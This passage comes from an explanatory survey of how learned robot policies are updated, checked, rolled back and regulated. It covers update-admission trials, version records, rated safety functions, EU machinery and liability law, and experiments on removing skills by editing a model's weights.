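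A second experiment suggests why. It used three sets of acceptance rules, the strictest of which was for workspaces shared with people. The prototype stopped every faulty candidate under all three, but Qin and colleagues report a "false accept rate" of 54 to 64 percent. They attribute the rise in this rate to the rejection of some good candidates, and only that interpretation is consistent with stopping every faulty one. It would mean that the prototype rejected more than half of the good updates.

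Isolated simulation caught 60 percent of the regressions detected, and shadow running caught the other 40 percent, including every case in which a candidate kept retrying. This probably overstates the value of shadow running on a real robot, because a candidate can retry a failed grasp only if its own actions have consequences, and here the shadow candidates ran in a parallel simulator where they did. The team also tested the upgraded skills with sensor noise, delays and shifted objects. Rollback restored safe operation in 79.6 percent of attempts, but this was also in a simulator, which can reset a scene instantly.

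The planted faults belonged to the same four categories as the checks, so the results may overstate how well the checks would catch faults that nobody anticipated. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a small trial on a real robot as a priority.

### Keeping a record of each version

To compare two versions, engineers need to know what went into each. *RoboLineage* (2026) presents open-source software that records this. Before training, the software creates a dataset lock, a fixed list of the chosen trials with a digital fingerprint for each file. A second record links the trained weights to that lock, the parent policy, the code version and a rollback target.

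After the evaluation, a language-model agent writes a deployment ticket that recommends releasing the policy, holding it back, returning to an earlier version or collecting more data. The ticket gives reasons, so engineers can tell whether the agent recommends holding a candidate because the tests covered too little or because it fails at a task its parent policy could do. The recommendation is advisory, and people approve the change and carry it out with their own tools.

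The RoboLineage team tested the software on real robots in eight tasks, with 60 trials each. Policies trained on data selected with RoboLineage succeeded 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 93.1 percent for data selected by experts. Work other than collecting the data fell from 89.7 to 13.7 minutes for every 30 trials. The automatic review mistakenly admitted 2.1 percent of the 194 recordings that experts had rejected.

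The record also helped the software choose what data to collect next. After three rounds of new demonstrations, the policies reached 83.3 percent success at stacking cubes and 78.9 percent at opening a drawer. When the planning software had no access to records from earlier rounds, the success rates were 70.0 and 66.7 percent. These experiments support keeping a history, but they did not test the dataset locks or deployment tickets separately, and they did not involve a fleet.

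### Robo-COP: deciding whether to adopt an update

Zhang and colleagues tested an admission process on real robots as well as in simulation. In their system, Robo-COP, a language model called the orchestrator writes short programs that combine scripted movements with calls to a pi-0.5 policy. It also keeps written notes on what has worked. The system repeats the following cycle while the robot does its assigned task:

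1. The robot attempts the task, and the orchestrator updates its notes. Automatic judges split the recording into skills and keep the successful ones, even if the attempt as a whole failed.
2. A second language model, the controller, decides whether to train or wait. It can choose training only after at least 30 attempts have supplied usable data, and it names up to four skills that the update should improve.
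3. The software fine-tunes the original pretrained policy on all the data collected so far. The result is the candidate.
4. For up to 25 attempts, the orchestrator tries the candidate first on relevant skills. If the candidate fails, the incumbent or a scripted movement can take over.
5. The system adopts the candidate or keeps the incumbent, then revises its notes.

Step 4 works like a canary release on a single robot, since the candidate's actions have real effects. To be adopted, it must satisfy two inequalities:

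succ(W) ≥ b − 0.1

r_c(s) ≥ r_inc(s) − 0.1

In the first check, succ(W) is the task success rate during the test window W, and b is the incumbent's success rate over up to 30 recent attempts. If the incumbent succeeded 60 percent of the time, the candidate needs at least 50 percent, or 13 successes in 25 attempts. The second check compares how often the candidate and the incumbent finish each skill s that an earlier update improved. This check is necessary because every candidate starts again from the original policy and may not relearn what its predecessor could do.

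The whole task can succeed even with a bad candidate, because the fallback may complete it. A language-model reviewer therefore also checks whether the candidate itself performed the target skills, and can veto the update. If the candidate acted in fewer than five attempts, the system discards it for lack of evidence.

The inequalities are fairly lenient. Each allows a loss of 10 percentage points, and an adopted candidate's results become part of the standard for the next one, so small losses could add up. The second inequality also counts a skill as finished if the arm simply stops moving, and it excludes skills the candidate has tried fewer than five times.

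### Revising the notes after a change

The orchestrator's notes can become wrong when the policy changes. Suppose they recommend a scripted movement for grasping a red block because the old policy kept failing. If the orchestrator follows this advice after an update, it will never try the new policy on the block, even though that policy can grasp it. The same problem occurs after a rollback, when the notes still contain warnings from the rejected candidate's failures that do not apply to the restored incumbent.

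Robo-COP therefore marks all advice against using the policy as unverified after each adoption or rejection. It keeps the advice and its history so the orchestrator can test the advice again. Notes like these belong in a release manifest too, because the surrounding software has adapted to one particular version.

### What Robo-COP's checks achieved

In simulation, Robo-COP rejected 5 of its 12 candidates. The averages given earlier for an unchanged policy, unchecked updates and Robo-COP come from ten tasks. Zhang and colleagues measured these success rates, in percent, after 100 learning attempts at each task:

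| Task | Robo-COP's decisions | Policy never changed | Unchecked updates | Robo-COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas in bin | No training | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Bananas out of bin | Adopted | 90 | 88 | 72 |
| Fill the empty bin | No training | 90 | 82 | 80 |
| Sort blocks | Adopted | 6 | 42 | 60 |
| Return the misplaced object | Rejected, then adopted | 92 | 50 | 86 |
| Recycle cup clutter | Adopted twice | 34 | 38 | 66 |
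| Recycle sort | Rejected, then adopted | 30 | 58 | 50 |
| Restack cans | Rejected twice | 32 | 26 | 62 |
| Biggest fruit | Rejected, then adopted | 90 | 82 | 76 |
| Fruits to bowl, except orange | No training | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| Average | | 64.8 | 65.8 | 73.8 |

Robo-COP did better on average, but the results on individual tasks make the comparison uncertain. On three of the six tasks where it adopted an update, Robo-COP did worse than the system whose policy never changed. On can stacking, both systems ended with the same weights, yet their success rates differed by 30 points, so the notes and chance can matter as much as an update. Without block sorting, Robo-COP's average lead shrinks from 9 points to 4. On that task, the unchanged system succeeded in 61 percent of its attempts during learning but only 6 percent of the final trials.

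Trying out candidates on the job did not lower average success. During the 100 learning attempts, Robo-COP succeeded 73.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.7 percent for the unchanged policy and 70.3 percent with unchecked updates.

The researchers then tested three tasks on a real arm, with 50 learning attempts and 20 final trials each. They shortened the test window to 10 attempts. Average success was 50.0 percent for Robo-COP and 38.3 percent for the system with an unchanged policy, and the whole difference came from one task:

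- **Moving a lid and the contents of a pot:** Robo-COP adopted an update and succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, compared with 7 for the unchanged policy.
- **Placing a cup and tape:** It rejected the candidate, and both systems succeeded 8 times.
- **Placing mustard and carrots:** The controller chose not to train, and both systems again succeeded 8 times. When the researchers forced an update and installed it without a check, success halved to 4 of 20.

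The forced update agrees with the controller's decision to wait, but a difference of four successes in 20 trials could be chance.

Robo-COP's inequalities measure success and finished skills, not harm, so a candidate that completed more tasks while striking nearby objects harder could satisfy both. Engineers could add limits on force or collisions, but a release process would still need a good repair to test. On the can-stacking task, rejecting both candidates left the original policy in use. That is reasonable if the original policy is merely clumsy, but if it has a fault that could injure someone, the robot needs other protection or has to stop working while engineers look for a better candidate.

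## Fifth view: keep safety functions outside the policy

Machine safety engineers argue that protection against injury should come from separate safety functions with a rated reliability, and should never depend on the policy. These functions work the same way whatever the policy commands, so a policy update can't weaken them.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, a safety function is one that serves to eliminate or reduce a risk and whose failure could increase it. Robot arms commonly have these:

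- A protective stop halts the arm when, for example, someone opens a gate.
- Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm as a person approaches.
- Force limiting keeps contact with a person below a set force.

The run-time filters described earlier can look similar, but they lack this rated reliability.

### One robot cell, from hazard to rating

Suppose an arm packs mugs into boxes, and every few minutes a worker comes to the bench to collect a full box. The engineers first set the limits of the cell: the objects, tools, speeds and people they expect, and foreseeable misuse such as reaching across the bench to save a falling mug. Then they list the hazards. The arm could strike the worker, the gripper could trap a hand against the bench, and a broken mug could cut someone. For each hazard, they estimate how likely and how severe an injury would be.

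The Machinery Regulation sets the order in which manufacturers must reduce these risks. They start with the design, for instance by rounding the gripper's edges. They then add protective measures, such as a laser scanner that stops the arm when someone crosses a line on the floor. They may rely on warnings, training and gloves only for the risk that remains. An emergency stop button is a backup and can't replace the scanner.

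The scanner's stop function needs a reliability target. ISO 13849-1, a widely used standard for safety-related control systems, has five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e. Engineers choose a level by asking whether the injury could be serious, whether people are often exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. In this cell the injury could be serious and exposure is frequent, but the worker can usually step back, so the stop function needs level d. At that level, the average probability of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. At one in a million, a robot that runs 4,000 hours a year would lose this protection about once in 250 years, and a fleet of fifty would lose it on one robot about every five years.

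Engineers can calculate these figures because the parts have known failure rates. The designs typically use two channels that check each other, so that a single fault stops the arm. A learned policy has no comparable failure rates, and demonstrating a rate of one failure per million hours by trial alone would take about three million hours without a failure.

Validation is the check that the finished cell does what the calculation assumes. The engineers disconnect one channel, trip the scanner and confirm that the arm stops and doesn't restart by itself. They also time the stop at full speed with the heaviest load, because the scanner must react while the worker is still at least this far from the arm:

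S = 1.6 · (t_react + t_stop) + v · t_react + d_stop + C

Here 1.6 m/s is the assumed walking speed, t_react is the time before braking starts, t_stop is the braking time, v is the arm's speed towards the worker and d_stop is its braking distance. C allows for measurement errors and for a hand that gets past the scanner before detection. If t_react is 0.1 s, t_stop is 0.4 s, v is 1 m/s, and d_stop and C are each 0.2 m, then S is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 m.

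### A working stop and an outdated assessment

Suppose the customer also wants to pack cast-iron pans and kitchen knives, and the vendor supplies a policy that can handle them. Nobody changes the scanner or the safety controller. With a pan in the gripper, the arm needs 0.6 seconds and 0.3 m to brake, so S rises to 1.72 m. If the line on the floor stays at 1.3 m, the scanner will trigger as designed, but the arm may still be moving when the worker reaches it.

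A robot holding a knife can also cut a worker while staying within its force limit, because the blade concentrates the force on a small area. A push of 100 newtons through a flat pad of 2 square centimetres gives a pressure of 50 newtons per square centimetre. The same push through a blade edge of 0.02 square centimetres gives 5,000 newtons per square centimetre.

A new policy can also use more of the arm's reach or speed than its predecessor did. Engineers can account for this by assessing the cell for the worst motion the safety functions allow, rather than for one policy's motions. A rated limit on speed and position then covers every later version. What the arm picks up is harder to limit, because that would require a sensor that reliably distinguishes a knife from a spatula.

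Repairs can cause the same problem. In a shared workspace, for example, the high detours that the AEGIS filter sometimes caused might raise the gripper to face height.

### What the robot standard covers

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2 covers the complete application and the cell around it, from design and commissioning to operation and maintenance (ISO, 2025). Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, while the old one required only a few. The revision also incorporated ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for robots that work alongside people, and sorted robots into two classes with different functional-safety requirements, according to an interview in KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*.

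The most important change for policy updates is the definition of an application. The controls manufacturer IDEC explains that an application now includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the robot, and that only a whole application can be approved as collaborative. An arm that was safe to stand beside while it packed mugs is therefore part of a different application once it packs knives. A learned policy does the job of a task program, so replacing it is most naturally treated as a change to the application too, and the integrator should review the risk assessment. The standard is voluntary.

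### When a modified robot becomes a new machine

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It covers changes by "physical or digital means", which includes new software. A change after the sale is a substantial modification only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
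- The risk calls for guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, and must repeat the conformity assessment and declare compliance on their own responsibility. Consumers who modify their own robots are exempt. If several companies have upgraded a machine, each may be responsible for its own part, though it can be hard to separate those responsibilities, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*.

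A weight edit that stops the robot from picking up the wrong cup would rarely meet these conditions. But if an integrator, without involving the manufacturer, fine-tunes the policy to handle knives, and the cell then needs a gate wired into the safety controller, the integrator has probably become the manufacturer of the modified cell. If gloves were enough to control the risk, the change would not qualify, even though the risk had risen. The definition is therefore a poor guide to when engineers should review their assessment, because many changes that fall outside it also need a review.

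The regulation also requires the machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. The machine must also be able to keep a log of uploaded safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Installing a new policy or rolling one back would leave evidence, but the five-year log would include the policy's versions only if the policy were safety software.

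Industry groups asked the Commission to delay these cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027 because the supporting standards were late, as CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) explains. They put the cost at more than €1 million per platform architecture, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) replied that companies that had not prepared during years of notice would not do so with more time. In November 2026, Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* still gave the January date.

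### When the safety function itself learns

The regulation is stricter when machine learning performs the safety function. If a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer can't certify it without an independent conformity assessment body. This rule doesn't apply to a manipulation policy as long as nobody relies on it to protect people, but it might apply to a learned filter that replaced the floor scanner.

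It is unclear whether a network with fixed weights counts as self-evolving. The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that most deployed models stop learning after training, but it favours an interpretation based on a system's capabilities as well as when it learns, so fixed weights alone would not settle the question. The Commission's guide should help, but its editors had not agreed by October 2026 on the text about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The four chapters published so far include one on software protection and control systems but none on substantial modification.

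Some policies keep learning at work, as in TIDE. The control system of such a self-evolving machine must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Even during a learning phase, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if this could lead to a hazardous situation. A vendor would therefore have to set the bounds of learning before the robot starts work.

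The EU's AI Act would have applied its own requirements for high-risk systems directly to machinery, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, signed on 8 July 2026, moves machinery out of that regime. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' safeguards unsettled. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages, and there is no record of why. The omnibus sets the same 2028 date for high-risk AI in other regulated products.

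### Security updates and liability

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including most connected robots. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, and the main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. They must then also provide security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Under the act's own definition, a substantial modification is a change that affects compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or alters the intended purpose that the manufacturer assessed. A robot sold before December 2027 comes under the main obligations only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards.

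The new EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) determines who pays after an injury. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Manufacturers could traditionally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. Under the new directive, this defence fails if the defect comes from a software update under their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

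The table applies these rules to a cell like the one that packs mugs, where the policy performs no safety function:

| Rule | Weight edit | Added filter | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Review the risk assessment and repeat the affected tests | The same; rate and validate the filter if people depend on it | Check that the old assessment fits today's tools, objects and layout |
| Machinery Regulation | Record the change; new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification | The same; log each version if it is safety software; independent assessment if it is a self-evolving safety component | Record the change; not a substantial modification if the manufacturer planned for it |
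| Cyber Resilience Act | Reassess security if compliance or the intended purpose changes | The same, including any new camera or network connection | Make sure the old version does not bring back a known vulnerability |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer answers for defects the edit introduces | The same; an outside company may be liable if it substantially modifies the robot | Manufacturer may be liable if the rollback removes a necessary safety update |

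Rollback can therefore be risky. If the vendor packages the policy together with the operating system, restoring last month's policy also undoes any security fixes made since then. Packaging them separately avoids this.

### Robots that need power to stay upright

Cutting the power makes most fixed arms safer, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over. ISO proposed a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively keep their balance, explaining that the published standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not deal with this hazard. The current draft covers only workplaces closed to the public, and a second part will deal with integrating the robots into applications. In June 2026, ISO still listed ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft, an early stage at which experts can change any requirement, so it does not yet set final requirements for a weight edit, a filter or a rollback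 on a humanoid.

Companies are already selling products for this gap. In June 2026, Nvidia announced Halos for Robotics, which it described as the industry's first full framework for robot safety (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*). It combines an industrial computer, a sensor link, safety software, and optional applications that use outside cameras or AI agents to adjust the robot's behaviour. An inspection laboratory helps customers prepare for certification by bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions. The first user is Agility, which makes the two-legged robot Digit. These are Nvidia's own claims, and preparing for certification does not guarantee it. An AI agent that adjusts behaviour would also need its own rating before anyone could rely on it as a safety function.

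### Approving changes in advance

US medical device law offers a way to update learned software without a new application each time. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without asking again. The FDA's 2024 guidance for AI software recommends that a plan contain:

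- a description of the specific changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol controls those risks

The device must keep its intended use. For example, the maker of software that marks fractures on X-rays could plan to retrain it for new scanners and release each version only if it finds at least as many fractures in a fixed set of test images.

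A plan for the packing cell could allow retraining on mugs of new shapes weighing up to 1 kilogram, with the same gripper, speed limit and workspace. It would not cover knives. It would name the tests, the number of robots in the canary release and the results that trigger a rollback. Such a plan would fit the Machinery Regulation quite well, because a change the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification.

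The comparison with medical devices has limits. The FDA reviews the plan for a medical device, but manufacturers assess most machinery themselves, so a robot vendor's plan might get no outside scrutiny. Testing is also harder, because every update to a manipulation policy needs physical trials, whereas stored images are enough to test software that reads X-rays. A plan can't describe the repair for a fault that nobody foresaw, but it could list restrictions approved in advance, such as a lower speed, a smaller workspace or the withdrawal of one task, so that the vendor could respond the same day.

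### What an assurance case must say about a new version

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It links each claim to evidence and lists the assumptions behind it. When the policy changes, engineers have to determine which claims the evidence still supports.

In the packing cell, stopping tests support the claim that the arm stops before a worker can reach it. The claim still holds under a new policy if the speed limit, the safety controller and the heaviest load stay the same. The claim that the arm never swings a mug over the edge of the bench may depend on trials of the old policy. Those trials provide little evidence about the new weights, so even if the safety functions have not changed, the engineers need new evidence or a rated position limit that makes the claim true for any policy.

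The case should therefore identify the exact version and configuration, state what changed and why, and justify each piece of old evidence it keeps. It should also describe the fault that prompted the correction and explain how the engineers know that the fault has gone or that something else contains it. After a rollback, the engineers can't simply reinstate the old case, because the original fault is back and the case applies only if the site still matches its assumptions.

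### Urgent repairs

Critics object that revalidation delays urgent repairs. If an engineer can fix a dangerous behavior in a day but the tests take three weeks, the robot may keep the fault until they finish. Revalidation also burdens small vendors most, and they may release fewer repairs as a result.

Defenders of the fifth view reply that the robot does not have to keep working with the fault. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer with reason to believe that a machine does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. The customer can stop the arm, slow it down or put a fence around it while testing continues. Keeping safety functions separate also shortens testing, because engineers only need to repeat the tests that the change could affect. Van der Zwaan (2026), whose company Solid Sands sells tools for qualifying software, argues that qualification should continue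 throughout the machine's life. Having the tests already prepared reduces the delay to a repair.

This reply is convincing for the arm that packs mugs, where a stop loses some production and harms nobody. It is weaker for a robot that falls when it loses power, or one that a disabled person relies on to eat. It also holds only if the safety functions cover the hazard. If the robot passes knives blade first, a rated stop and an intact force limit neither make it safe to keep running the old policy nor show that the quick repair works.

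## Can one behaviour be removed without damaging others?

The case for weight editing depends on each edit being local, meaning that it stops one behaviour without changing the robot's other skills. An edit that isn't local fixes a known fault but introduces unknown ones. Critics expect edits to damage other skills because skills share parameters, as in the earlier example of grasping a red cup and a blue one.

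Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, removed ten skills from a simulated robot's policy, one at a time. After each edit, they ran trials of the removed skill and the other nine.

### Subtracting a skill

Their edit is about as simple as an edit can be. Engineers first fine-tune a copy of a base model on one skill, which produces an expert. The task vector τ is the change that this training made to the weights:

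τ = θ_expert − θ_base

To remove the skill from a policy that has many, they subtract the vector:

θ_edited = θ_policy − α · τ

Here α sets the strength of the edit. The subtraction takes less than a second and needs no data, although training each expert took 6 to 18 hours.

Suppose a policy has only two weights. Training the base model, (0, 0), on drawer opening moves it to (1, 0.2), so the task vector is (1, 0.2). The working policy, (1, 1), can open a drawer and push a plate. Opening the drawer requires a first weight of at least 0.5, and pushing the plate requires a second weight of at least 0.8. Subtracting α times the task vector with α = 0.75 gives (1 − 0.75, 1 − 0.15) = (0.25, 0.85), so the robot can no longer open the drawer but can still push the plate. With α = 1.25, the weights are (−0.25, 0.75), and both skills fail.

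Nobody knows such thresholds for a policy with over a billion weights, so engineers have to run the robot to see what an edit has changed. Prediction error on recorded demonstrations is a poor substitute, because when the robot is running, each action changes what it sees next. In one comparison, subtracting a task vector raised this error by 0.09 and left another skill with a 90 percent success rate. Adding two task vectors raised the error by only 0.05, but the success rate for that same skill fell to zero.

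### Ten edits, three outcomes

The ten skills come from LIBERO's Goal suite, where the robot handles a few objects around a stove and a cabinet. Wang and colleagues ran 20 trials of every skill after each edit, with α = 1:

- Five edits separated the removed skill from the others. Success at the removed skill fell to 15 percent or less, while the other nine kept an average of 58 percent of their earlier success.
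- Three edits failed to remove their target. The robot still turned on the stove and put the bowl on it every time, and put the bowl on the cabinet in 30 percent of trials.
- Two edits, aimed at putting the bowl on the plate and the wine bottle on the rack, reduced all ten skills to zero.

Even the edits that failed to remove the targeted behaviour damaged other skills. After one such edit, meant to stop the robot putting the bowl on the stove, its success rate on other skills fell to 44 percent of its earlier level.

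The team then chose the best α for each of the five separable skills and tested the edits again from new starting positions. In the results below, retention is a skill's success rate after the edit divided by its rate before, averaged over the nine other skills:

| Removed skill | α | Successes at removed skill | Mean retention of the others (%) | Success at the worst-hit other skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
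| Open the middle drawer | 0.75 | 0 of 20 | 78 | 35 |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65 | 0 |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 48 | 0 |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65 | 0 |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 1.25 | 0 of 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | | 0 | 52 | |

Every edit removed its target but seriously damaged at least one other skill. Removing the cream cheese task completely did much more damage than mostly removing it. At α = 1, the robot still succeeded at this task in 15 percent of trials, and the other skills kept 64 percent of their success. Raising α to 1.25 eliminated the remaining successes, but also almost all success on the other skills.

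Removing the middle-drawer skill cut success at the top-drawer task from 17 to 7 of 20 trials, which is unsurprising because both tasks involve pulling out a drawer. But it also cut success at putting the wine bottle on the rack from 19 to 8, which an engineer who tested only obviously related skills would have missed.

The right subtraction strength (α) also varies between training runs. When the researchers trained the middle-drawer expert twice more with the same settings and subtracted the new vectors at α = 1, the policy still succeeded at the target skill in 70 percent of trials with one vector and 5 percent with the other, compared with 0 percent with the original. Engineers would therefore have to tune α again for each new expert, using trials of every skill.

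### What causes the damage

To check whether any change of this size would ruin a skill, Wang and colleagues moved the weights by the same distance in a random direction. Success at opening the middle drawer fell only from 100 to 75 percent, so the direction of the task vector matters for removing its target. But the random change cut success at the top-drawer task from 95 to 40 percent. Some skills seem fragile under any large change, so shared parameters may not explain all the damage.

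Engineers cannot rule out damage to other skills just by checking that the task vectors are at right angles. The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It averaged about 0.01 between skills, yet many edits still harmed other skills. The two-weight example shows how this can happen if the drawer vector is (1, 0), the plate vector is at right angles to it at (0, 1), and pushing the plate needs the two weights to add up to at least 1.5. Subtracting 0.75 of the drawer vector from (1, 1) leaves a total of 1.25, so the plate skill fails.

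The team also devised a score for how much a small edit shifts the policy's internal activity on the skill it targets compared with other skills. On the Goal suite, the score ranked skills fairly well by whether an edit could remove them. On the Spatial suite, the only skill that an edit fully removed had the lowest score.

### Other tasks and other policies

The results depended more on the tasks than on how the policy produces motion. MergeVLA, the policy in the main experiment, outputs continuous numbers directly, OpenVLA uses action tokens and pi-0.5 uses flow matching. An edit counts as separating the skills here if success at its target falls to 20 percent or less while the others average at least 40 percent:

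| Policy | Task suite | Edits that separated the skills | Average success at the other skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MergeVLA | Goal | 5 of 10 | 38 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 3 of 3 | 51 |
| pi-0.5 | Goal | 3 of 4 | 55 |
| MergeVLA | Spatial | 0 of 4 | 62 |
| MergeVLA | Object | 0 of 4 | 6 |
| MergeVLA | Long | 0 of 4 | 12 |
| pi-0.5 | Long | 0 of 4 | 3 |

The Spatial average is high only because two of the edits had almost no effect on anything. In the Object suite, every task involves picking up an item and putting it in a basket, and the tasks in Long share many of their steps. This fits the critics' prediction that skills with common movements fail together, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. If it is right, the prospects for removing one behaviour safely are worst in a warehouse robot, whose jobs may all be versions of picking and placing. They may also be poor for the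 faults that engineers most want to remove, because a faulty movement can closely resemble the correct one. Mistakenly reaching for the red cup instead of the blue one is closer to the correct movement than opening a drawer is to pushing a plate.

Removing several skills at once failed even on the Goal suite. Removing two, each at a reduced strength of 0.71, left the remaining skills with an average success rate of 10 percent. Removing three or more reduced every skill to zero. Removing two skills one after the other also failed, as did adjusting the vectors to reduce interference between them. A vendor that finds a new fault every few months could not keep using this method.

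### Edits that train on the skills to keep

Subtraction uses no information about the other skills, so it may be an unfairly weak example of weight editing. Wang and colleagues therefore compared it with three methods that train the policy, and with full retraining on everything except the removed skill. All of them removed the middle-drawer skill completely, in 20 trials from the new starting positions. They had these effects on the other nine:

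| Version | Average success at the other skills (%) | Success at the worst-hit skill (%) | Needs a retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93.3 | 85 | – |
| Subtraction | 73.9 | 35 | No |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | No |
| NegGrad+ | 66.1 | 0 | Yes |
| Gradient-Difference | 88.3 | 35 | Yes |
| Retrained without the skill | 95.6 | 85 | Yes |

NegGrad+ and Gradient-Difference both raise the error on the forget set while training on the retain set. Gradient-Difference came within five points of the unedited policy's average, which is good evidence that a retain set can make an edit much more local. Despite that average, success at the top-drawer task fell from 17 to 7 of 20 trials, the same drop as after subtraction. The retrained policy succeeded at that task 18 times. This model can therefore have one drawer skill without the other, but the edits did not achieve this.

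This comparison covers only the skill that subtraction had removed with the least damage, and only one run of each training method, so it can't establish which method is best in general.

Other studies of editing with a retain set report encouraging averages, but they tested fewer unrelated skills. Ranjan and Polyzou give one figure for task success and a few for retained behaviour, without a breakdown by skill. Lee and colleagues' SOUL edit preserved 89 percent of what had worked before, but they tested only picking and placing, so their results do not show whether the edited robot could still open a drawer or press a button. These methods may really retain more, but an average over a few similar tasks could also miss the kind of loss that Gradient-Difference caused.

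### Masked or erased

An edit can stop a behaviour without erasing what the policy learned. One test is to retrain the edited policy on the removed skill. If the edit erased the skill, relearning it should take about as long as learning it from scratch.

Wang and colleagues subtracted the middle-drawer skill from a policy, then trained the edited policy and the base model on that task. After 250 training steps, the edited policy opened the drawer in 17 of 20 trials, while the base model, which had never learned the task, failed every time. After 500 steps, the edited policy succeeded in 19 trials and the base model in 20. The edited policy's quick recovery suggests that subtraction had masked the skill but left most of it in the weights. The policy's internal activity on the drawer task also stayed close to the original, with an average similarity of 0.89, where 1 is identical.

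The mask also removed the behaviour when the instruction was reworded. With three reworded instructions, the unedited policy succeeded in 80 to 95 percent of trials, while the edited policy failed every time.

The relearning test covered only one skill and one training run, and the base model was a weak comparison. It had not been fine-tuned on the drawer task or the other nine, so the edited policy may have had a head start from knowing the same objects and surroundings. The policy retrained without the drawer skill would have been a fairer comparison. If that policy learned the skill as quickly as the edited one, the test would provide little evidence about masking.

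It is also unclear whether more elaborate methods remove knowledge or mainly suppress its expression, and Ranjan and Polyzou leave this question to future work for VLA-Forget. Suppression may be enough for a robot whose policy never changes again, but it is riskier in a fleet that keeps learning.

### Forgetting during ordinary fine-tuning

Teaching from human corrections can also damage skills that nobody meant to change. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured this on real robots. They fine-tuned pi-0.5 on five one-armed tasks in turn, and separately on five two-armed tasks. They then scored progress on each task from 0 to 100, and the scores fit ten trials per task:

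| Training | One-armed tasks, average score | Two-armed tasks, average score |
|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| One task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| All five tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One after another, with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |

Without replay, a policy that had learned to hang a cup on a rack scored zero at it after training on three more tasks. Replay means mixing some demonstrations of earlier tasks into the training for each new one. In this experiment, one training batch in five came from a set of stored demonstrations a fifth the size of one task's data. Much smaller sets also worked. With one demonstration of each earlier one-armed task, scores on those tasks fell by about 9 points on average, compared with 81 without replay.

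Replay needs more care when the tasks differ greatly. When the researchers alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks, training on the one-armed tasks damaged the two-armed skills, so they had to replay more often and favour two-armed examples. They also found that action scaling has to stay the same across tasks.

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) sound more optimistic in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, but the resistance they describe also depends on replay. In simulation, pi-0 forgot almost nothing when training included a fifth of each earlier task's data. Without replay, its success rate on earlier tasks in the Object suite fell by an average of about 70 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues found similar losses without replay, although they argue that simulated benchmarks understate forgetting.

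The forgotten skills also came back quickly. After pi-0 had been trained on a new task, Liu and colleagues took the part of it that processes images and language and used it to relearn the previous task. The policy regained its best earlier performance in 6 to 11 percent of the original training steps. A small policy without pretraining usually needed more steps than it had the first time. Ordinary forgetting in a large pretrained policy therefore looks much like the masking that Wang and colleagues describe. A little training may be enough to bring back a skill that has disappeared, including a dangerous one.

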